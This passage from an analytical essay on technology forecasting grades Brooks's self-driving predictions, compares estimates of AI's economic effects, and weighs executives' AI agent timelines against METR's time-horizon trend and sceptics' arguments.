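| A first service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct, unless the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 count |
| Services over larger areas in 10 major US cities, with cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Correct, since Waymo passed 10 cities in 2026 (and its cars have no such second use) |
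| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open, with Waymo in 15 |
| A service in one major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere, even within a restricted area | 2032 | Disputed, since Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by 2024 |
| A service on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

This is a far better record than the executives', and in 2018 many readers thought Brooks too pessimistic. But "no earlier than" (NET) forecasts are easy to get right when progress is slow, because NET 2028 is correct whether the event happens in 2028 or 2090. Only one of the 18 entries in his table on cars has a BY date. In it, Brooks predicted that some major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of being wrong. Someone who had written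 "not before 2050" beside all 18 entries would have done about as well so far.

Brooks forecast that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he calls the forecast "probably wildly optimistic", but it counts as correct because it gave only an earliest date. Giving both an earliest and a latest date for each event, or a probability for each year, would have exposed errors in both directions.

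#### Hemming and hawing

In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing", for developments that look like ones he had expected to take much longer but aren't what companies had promised. Waymo is his main example. He admits that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" his 2032 entry, eight years early, but discounts it for two reasons.

One of Brooks's arguments is that people help the cars remotely, whereas in 2018, he argues, everyone took "self-driving" to mean that nobody would. This has some merit, because robotaxis were meant to save the cost of a driver, and helpers reduce that saving. But the entry didn't mention helpers, and Brooks has never said how much help is too much. At 4 stops per 100 rides, no one intervenes in most trips.

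Brooks's other reason is better, because it rests on the original wording. The entry requires "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off places, and Waymo chooses where to stop. It rarely leaves Brooks at his door, and on one trip in 2026 it dropped him somewhere else even after he spent 20 minutes talking to customer support. Human taxi drivers can't stop everywhere either, so how much this matters depends on how literally one takes "arbitrary". A neutral grader would probably mark the entry wrong, or at best half right.

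Brooks has also applied the rule unevenly. In July 2026 he said he would count services with remote helpers towards the 50-city forecast, as long as no safety driver sat in front. He expects to win that forecast even so. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 entry, he would have only the argument about drop-offs left.

#### Fifty cities

Brooks declared the 50-city forecast correct 18 months early. He assumed that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to quintuple in 2027. Waymo has instead reached 15 cities, so it would need to grow by a factor of 3.3 to get to 50. But it serves or has announced only 30 cities in total.

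The forecast could still get close, depending on what counts as a city. Waymo lists the San Francisco Bay Area as one place, but it includes San Jose and Oakland, both among the 100 biggest US cities, and the Phoenix and Dallas areas each contain several more. If Waymo opened all 30 areas by the end of 2027 and covered their large suburbs, a count by municipality might come near 50. That would require a much faster pace than this year's, so Brooks will very likely be right, but he gave his verdict earlier than he needed to.

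Brooks has clearly been too pessimistic about Tesla. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* named Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the only American companies that mattered. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Tesla's Cybercab carried its first public passengers eight months later. The service remains small, and his broader claim runs to 2036, but he erred in the direction that his "no earlier than" dates were supposed to guard against.

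### Four speeds

Brooks thinks most bad forecasts come from taking the speed of one process for that of another. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay he published in August 2026, he separates four:

- A research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes far longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can build in about a year. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later hardly any AI advertisement was about anything else.
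- Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, which needs factories and supply chains.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

Brooks dates the stages for self-driving cars from his own experience. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later, the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race run by the US military's research agency DARPA, made the idea look practical. In 2012 he rode in one of Google's cars onto a highway and safely back. The first driverless rides for the public came in 2020, and the fleet reached its present size of about 4,000 in 2026, 39 years after the Munich demonstration. Brooks puts all 4,000 cars in San Francisco, but that is roughly the national total.

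The hype peaked midway through this period. The promises in the first table came three to seven years after Brooks's ride, when the cars could already handle an ordinary trip well. Executives seem to have assumed that the remaining work would go as quickly as the progress they had just seen. Altman's timetable allows one year between AI making discoveries and robots creating serious economic value, but on Brooks's scales the hype alone takes about that long.

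Deployment is now fairly fast. Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026, doubling roughly every 12 months. At that rate it would reach about 9,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports that Waymo aims for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To meet the first target, Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

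Any effect on the whole economy has barely begun, since only about one American car in 65,000 is a Waymo. If Brooks's 50 years started with the first public rides in 2020, they would end in 2070. The 50-year figure deserves less trust than the other three numbers, because Brooks supports it with a handful of examples, such as electrification and container shipping, and doesn't say how he chose them. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year from 4,000 cars, it would make up a tenth of all American cars by about 2039. Growth that fast seldom lasts so long, but even moderately slower growth would reach a tenth well before 2070.

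When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. They do, but the reader could still be right. ChatGPT's rapid spread is hard to reconcile with software taking 20 years to deploy, unless deployment means more than use. Brooks seems to use the word mostly for firms rebuilding their business around a new tool.

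## Estimates of AI's effect on economic output, 2023 to 2026

Brooks's time scales describe how long a technology takes to reshape an economy. Since 2023, economists, banks and consultants have also estimated how much AI will add to economic output, and their highest estimates are more than ten times the lowest. A short formula shows where most of the gap comes from.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, uses this formula:

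gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu's estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. With his inputs, an economy that spends $100 on production spends $4.60 of it on tasks that AI makes 14.4% cheaper. The same output then costs about 66 cents less ($4.60 × 0.144), and the freed labour and capital can produce about 0.66% more, which is his estimate for a whole decade. The rule is accurate only for small changes, because large savings would also move people and money between tasks.

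Acemoglu's 4.6% figure combines results from two studies. Eloundou and colleagues rated which tasks could be done much faster with language models and software built on them. Acemoglu took from their work that AI could transform about 20% of tasks by value. They didn't estimate when this would happen, so he borrowed a result about computer vision from Thompson and colleagues, who estimated that automation would pay for itself within ten years in 23% of the tasks that vision software can do. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6%.

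The 14.4% figure is based on two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, which imply an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over 53% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Acemoglu left out the adjustment for labour's share when he explained the estimate to Nathan and Grimberg (2024) in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report. Multiplying the figures he gave there, 4.6% and 27%, gives 1.2%.

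He then lowers the productivity estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Firms respond to higher productivity by investing more, so the estimated effect on GDP is larger, at about 0.9%. The figures have changed a little between versions. The first draft put the productivity gain at 0.71%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives a range of 1.1% to 1.6% for GDP.

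The 23% figure is probably the weakest input because it is based on the cost of vision software. A company usually has to adapt a vision system to one job and install it on site, whereas millions of customers can rent the same language model. The figure may therefore greatly understate the share of writing or programming tasks worth automating.

Acemoglu also left out a third experiment, in which programmers using GitHub's Copilot saved 56%, because the task was very simple and Copilot had trained extensively on that kind of work. That was a reasonable choice, and including the experiment would raise the final estimate only to about 0.9%.

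### How others reached larger numbers

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year. They used a US government database of what people do in more than 900 occupations, and assumed AI could do 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. They excluded jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour. On these assumptions, they estimated that AI could automate 25% of work in the US and 18% worldwide.

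Rather than multiply this share by a cost saving, they assumed that AI would fully displace about 7% of American workers, most of whom would find slightly less productive jobs, and would raise the productivity of another 63%. Together these effects would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) for ten years.

Acemoglu's formula can still be used to work out what Goldman's numbers would require. Nathan and Grimberg report that Briggs's later estimate for the United States is a 9% rise in productivity over a decade. The table starts from Acemoglu's figures and changes one input at a time.

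| Assumption | Share of tasks | Saving per task | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Every task within AI's reach is worth automating | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Goldman's share of tasks | 25% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Goldman's share, with the saving needed to reach 9% | 25% | 36% | 9% |

Most of the difference comes from the share of tasks automated, mainly because the higher estimate includes tasks whether or not automating them would save money. Briggs accepts that automating many of these tasks is too expensive today but expects costs to fall, as they usually do with new technologies. His colleague Jim Covello, Goldman's head of equity research, doubted that they would fall far enough. The remaining gap, between 3.6% and 9%, comes from effects that Acemoglu's formula excludes, such as displaced workers moving to other jobs and new kinds of work,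 and from any larger saving per task.

Goldman's estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If AI could only do tasks as easy as skimming a short article for its main point, the boost would be 0.3 percentage points a year instead of 1.5. If it could do tasks as hard as analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, the boost would be 2.9 points. If the gains were spread over 20 years, which Brooks considers the minimum for deploying software at scale, the 1.5-point estimate would fall by roughly half.

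The consulting firm McKinsey's June 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI* listed 63 business uses, estimated what each could save or earn worldwide, and added them up to get $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Goldman's figures imply a world economy of about $100 trillion, so McKinsey's total is about 2.6% to 4.4% of world output. At Acemoglu's saving of 14.4% per task, AI would have to affect 18% to 31% of all tasks to produce that much. McKinsey in effect valued what AI could do if businesses adopted it nearly everywhere, while Acemoglu estimated what they would adopt in ten years. McKinsey's figure also measures value to businesses, and some of that value could be taken from competitors, which would add nothing to GDP.

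Later academic estimates fall between these extremes. Aghion and Bunel also started from Eloundou's ratings, but estimated total factor productivity gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, about 8 to 20 times Acemoglu's. This gap suggests that economists disagree mainly about adoption and savings, rather than about which tasks a language model can help with.

### Objections to the formula

One objection is that Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI systems of about 2023, and AI keeps improving. The formula can account for this, since better and cheaper models would raise both inputs. Doubling each would quadruple the gain, to about 2.6%.

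Acemoglu agreed that models would improve but doubted that more data and computing power would improve them quickly. He pointed out that there is no clear way to measure when customer service has become twice as good, and that more text from Reddit won't necessarily help a support agent fix a customer's video service. He also thought that good data might run short, and that predicting the next word might be a poor route to human-like reasoning. Models have since improved much faster than this reply suggests, especially at programming and mathematics. His doubts about how quickly businesses will adopt them have proved more accurate.

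The formula also leaves out new tasks, because it counts only savings on work that people already do. Goldman cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues showing that 60% of American workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu replies that new tasks are "not a law of nature" and that nobody yet knows where AI's new tasks will come from. Autor's evidence covers 80 years, so it is a weak guide to the next ten. Goldman also cites a study by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that found that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created work for them.

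A more serious omission from Acemoglu's estimate is faster research. Cheaper tasks raise output once, but faster research could add to growth every year. If it lifted the growth of total factor productivity from 1.0% to 1.2% a year, productivity would be 2% higher after a decade than otherwise, three times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu accepts that AI could transform scientific discovery, perhaps over 20 to 30 years, but expected few if any such changes within ten. About two years after he said this, AI systems were making mathematical discoveries, but these add little to output until someone turns them into something people will pay for.

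### A survey of five groups

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people for their forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046. The study ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public.

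The survey took about eight hours on average, and only 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for location and experience. Weighting can't correct for whatever made some people more willing than others to complete such a long survey about AI.

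Participants forecast how they expected the economy to develop, then how it would develop under each of three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

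On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Coding agents were often finishing day-long jobs by late 2026, so at least the software part of the slow scenario now looks too cautious.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI industry and policy | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025 to 2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
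| Annual GDP growth, 2045 to 2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

GDP growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025, so the groups expected almost no acceleration even though most thought AI would improve a lot. The economists' most common reason was that technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The historical data displayed prominently beside the survey questions may also have influenced the forecasts.

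About 62% of American adults were working or looking for work in early 2026. Economists expected that share to fall to 59.2% by 2050 with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing, and to 55% with rapid progress. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The economists expected little open unemployment, with a median forecast of 5% for 2030, or 6% with rapid progress.

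The surveyed economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. In that scenario, they expected labour productivity to grow by 3.2% a year by 2030, about 1.3 points faster than in 2025. That increase is close to the 1.5-point boost in Goldman's central estimate. With slow progress, they expected almost no boost, which is close to Acemoglu's result.

#### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of spread, of economists' forecasts. If Y is GDP growth and S is the AI scenario, then

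Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of growth forecasts once the scenario is known. The second is the spread from not knowing which scenario will happen. The researchers then divided each term into disagreement between economists and each economist's own uncertainty.

Individual uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the total variance in forecasts of growth for 2025 to 2029. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3%. So about 98% of the disagreement was about AI's effects, and 2% was about AI progress.

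The raw forecasts show why the second share is small. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a probability below 7%, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. Since rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to expected growth, that 13-point gap changes a growth forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. But when economists were told to assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

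The 2% is probably too low, though, because the calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed much more about how likely these were, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Their median growth forecasts also differed, at 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress. Merging the scenarios therefore counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Economists may also have imagined quite different systems when asked to assume rapid progress.

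Still, the main finding has some independent support. In February 2026, members of the LEAP panel thought rapid progress was more likely than the economists in this survey had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

### When the estimates fall due

None of these estimates had reached its final date by December 2026, and some don't have one.

| Estimate | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity at most 0.66% higher | About 2034, ten years after the first draft |
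| Hatzius and colleagues | US labour productivity growth 1.5 points a year higher for ten years | None, because the ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted AI |
| Goldman Sachs, later forecast | A measurable effect on US GDP, then 0.4 points of extra annual growth | 2027 for the first, 2034 for the second |
| McKinsey | Value of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year | None |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' median | US GDP growth averaging 2.5% a year | End of 2029, then 2045 to 2049 |

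Goldman's later forecast is much smaller than its headline figure because underlying productivity growth was slowing and Goldman's ordinary growth forecasts already included some technical progress. Adding the full boost would have counted part of it twice. The first forecast date to arrive is 2027, but Goldman didn't say how large an effect would count as "measurable". In March 2026 its economists still found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, according to Fortune (2026).

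Acemoglu's estimate will be hard to confirm even in 2034, because an effect of less than 0.07 points a year is too small to separate from everything else that affects productivity. A clear boom caused by AI would refute it, however. Goldman's 1.5 points would be much easier to detect, because it would double the recent rate of productivity growth. The survey's GDP forecasts will be the easiest to check, because official statistics report GDP, but a correct forecast of total growth won't show how much of it came from AI.

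## The dated forecasts of 2024 and 2025 and the reasoning behind them

Most of the economists' estimates are for years from now or have no date. Executives at companies building AI agents set much shorter deadlines, some only months away, and defended them mainly by extrapolating trends in what AI can do.

### What the executives forecast

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks.

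Altman (2025) made a more modest forecast in *Reflections*, an essay from early January 2025. He wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, and that they might "materially change the output of companies". A few agents at a few companies would have been enough to make the forecast true, and he hedged even that with "may". A month later, in *Three Observations*, he described a coding agent that would "eventually" handle most of what a fairly junior engineer does, on tasks "up to a couple of days long" and with a lot of supervision.

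On 10 March 2025, Amodei made the boldest forecast about coding. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The deadlines were therefore June to September 2025 and March 2026.

He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced", which is a natural reading but adds a word that he didn't use. The word matters, because Fortune (2026) later judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic itself, while AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. (That article also gave his deadline as six to nine months.)

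Amodei also distinguished writing code from doing a programmer's whole job. He expected people to keep deciding what a program should do, how its parts fit together and whether it was secure, though he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too. Fortune (2026) reported that he went further at Davos in January 2026, where he thought AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering, a forecast that comes due between July 2026 and January 2027.

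OpenAI set two targets in a livestream on 28 October 2025: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). It is unclear how firmly OpenAI meant the first date. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as calling it "plausible", while The Information described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI declared the intern goal met in September 2026 and kept the 2028 date.

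### The argument from trends

Amodei's main argument was that AI had improved steadily for years and would keep improving. In 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would help people code and earn billions of dollars. Those predictions had come true, so he expected the same trends to lead, in another two to four years, to models that could do any remote job, including tasks that take months. He was 70% to 80% confident of this, but gave no probability for his forecast about code.

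Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion improves a model about as much as raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion. Steady progress then requires exponential growth in spending, unless better methods make up the difference. Altman saw no reason for that growth to stop, because he thought the economic value of intelligence rises even faster than its cost.

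Neither argument gives a date by itself, so forecasters usually turn to METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR measured a model's horizon. METR assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One short task (3 seconds) was to identify which of four files was a shell script, and one long task (8 hours) was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours in total attempting most of the tasks. The length of each task was the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took. Each model then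 tried each task about eight times, software scored the attempts, and METR calculated the model's horizon from its success rates.

The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days, or seven months. If that continues, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

where H0 is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months.

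The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, D. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the best model 18 months later would have a horizon of 2^(18/7), or 5.9 hours, which is less than a working day. If it doubles every four months, the horizon would be 2^(18/4), or 22.6 hours, which is nearly three working days. The second forecast is by then 3.8 times the first, and this ratio doubles about every nine months.

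| Month | Forecast with D = 7 | Forecast with D = 4 | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| August 2026 | 5.9 hours | 22.6 hours | No reliable figure from the tasks METR was using by May |
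| February 2028 | 35 hours | 512 hours | |

Both values of D come from METR's data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more and longer tasks and still found a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period, but 131 days from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on. For a task that takes a person a month (167 working hours), the forecast date is mid-2029 with a seven-month doubling time and August 2027 with a four-month one.

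The faster forecast has been much more accurate so far, but even it was too slow by February 2026. Going from 1 hour to 12 in a year implies a doubling time of about 3.3 months, but the individual measurements are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.8 to 12 hours, which barely rules out the slower forecast.

Forecasts of a sudden jump were less accurate than extrapolating the trend. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by then. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's new GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

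Then METR started to run out of hard tasks. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment.

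### How much the trend can support

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which would move the forecast date by about five months if the doubling time is four months.

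However, some doublings of the horizon take more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 3.5 minutes, so part of the rapid growth up to early 2025 was easier than it looked. This can't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

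METR says a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do 12 hours of a professional's job. Its tasks are well specified and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer measures of success. The people METR timed were also new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

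The companies' internal data imply much shorter horizons than extrapolations from METR's chart. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, in October, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours on its own researchers' work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

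Some of this gap may exist because OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project. If so, METR's own comparison suggests that this accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 unexplained. A constant gap of 33 times would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 20 months with a four-month doubling time. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the gap continues to widen, the trend in METR's tasks will be a poor guide to when agents can do real jobs. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it will, but this is probably the most important uncertainty in the argument.

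### Why agents were expected before science and robots

The order of Altman's timetable is better justified than its dates. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code that companies could train models on, often with a record of each change and the reason for it. Code is also easy to check, which helps with reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can run and test a program in seconds, without a person reading anything. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and suggested that easy checking was the reason.

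Most scientific discoveries are much harder to check. A proposed drug needs laboratory work and then years of trials, and it can take even longer to learn whether a research question was a good choice. This problem appeared on a small scale in METR's November tests, where models had to design new evaluations of AI and METR's staff found none of them useful. Similarly, OpenAI's figures from September showed that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of its research agents' output. Mathematics is an exception because a computer can check a formal proof, so there was good reason to expect discoveries there first.

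Robots have neither advantage. The internet has no record of the forces and joint movements people use to fold shirts or load dishwashers, so companies have to collect much of the data themselves, often by having people control robots remotely. Practice is also slow. A robot that takes two minutes to fold a shirt can try at most 720 times a day, whereas a company can run many thousands of coding attempts at once. Simulators help, but they reproduce soft objects and friction imperfectly. Even once the software works, someone still has to build and maintain the robots.

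This order was a recent idea. Altman wrote in April 2022 that ten years earlier most people had expected AI to affect physical work first, then mental work, and then perhaps creative work, but that the opposite order now looked likely. He took this as a reminder that AI is very hard to predict.

### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, made the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that even if invention is fast, adoption is limited by how quickly institutions can change, and is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories, because owners gained little until they redesigned the buildings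 and the flow of work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

They also point out that the number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how much they use it. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

A company can, however, rent a coding agent in minutes without rebuilding anything, which is a good reason to expect faster adoption than electricity had, at least for programming. That reason is weaker for hospitals or banks, which have to decide who checks the agent's work and who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also compatible with METR's trend, because the forecast is about adoption and the trend is about capability. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he wasn't surprised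 models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's computer vision team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that this would be the "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents. He thought the agents themselves were the obstacle, because they could not yet remember what they learned on the job or use a computer well enough to replace an employee. He guessed that fixing such problems would take about ten years. He had learned from working on self-driving cars that each "nine" of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before.

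A simple model shows how much time the nines might take. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) asks whether agents fail at a constant rate per minute of task length. If they do, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

p = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon could then do tasks of only about 10 minutes with 99% reliability, and 1 minute with 99.9%. Each extra nine shortens the task by a factor of about ten, which takes 3.3 doublings to win back. That is 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 23 months if it doubles every seven.

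On these assumptions, the best agents would do 12-hour tasks with 99.9% reliability by about 2029 if the fast trend holds and 2031 if the slow one does. Karpathy's forecast of ten years would then be somewhat too pessimistic, but much closer than "2025" for any job that needs such reliability. The calculation applies only to tidy tasks like METR's, and METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon directly. Many jobs also need much less reliability. For example, a programmer can reject bad code and ask again.

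Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, made the most testable sceptical forecast. In June 2025 it predicted that businesses would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, and the others had mostly relabelled older products such as chatbots.

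Gartner's forecast is less pessimistic than it sounds. In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of everyday work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Companies often cancel projects while a technology is spreading, especially when it is cheap to try. The cancellation forecast will be hard to check, because nobody has a full list of agent projects and companies rarely announce cancellations.

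### Incentives and inside knowledge

A common objection to the executives' forecasts is that they help to raise money, and the timing often fits. In the essay that forecast agents joining the workforce, Altman also wrote that OpenAI had turned out to need a "crazy amount of capital". OpenAI announced its research targets alongside plans for $1.4 trillion of computing, on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, as *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (2025) notes. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, two weeks before Amodei's forecast about code. The executives have other motives too. In the same conversation, Amodei argued for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which matter more if powerful AI is close.

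The usual reply is that executives know things outsiders don't, because they have tested models that the public won't see for months. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that within a few years "everyone will see what we see". The reply is at least partly true. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) describes the unusual access that Anthropic gave METR. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR sells no models, so the company's private evidence can't have been mere salesmanship. But METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's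 own researchers were uncertain about it.

Inside knowledge is useful only for some forecasts. If horizons double every four months, an executive who has a model four months before its release is one doubling ahead of the public. That lead helps considerably in predicting what models will do within six months. It helps much less in predicting what robots will do in three years, and hardly at all in predicting how quickly a bank will change its procedures.

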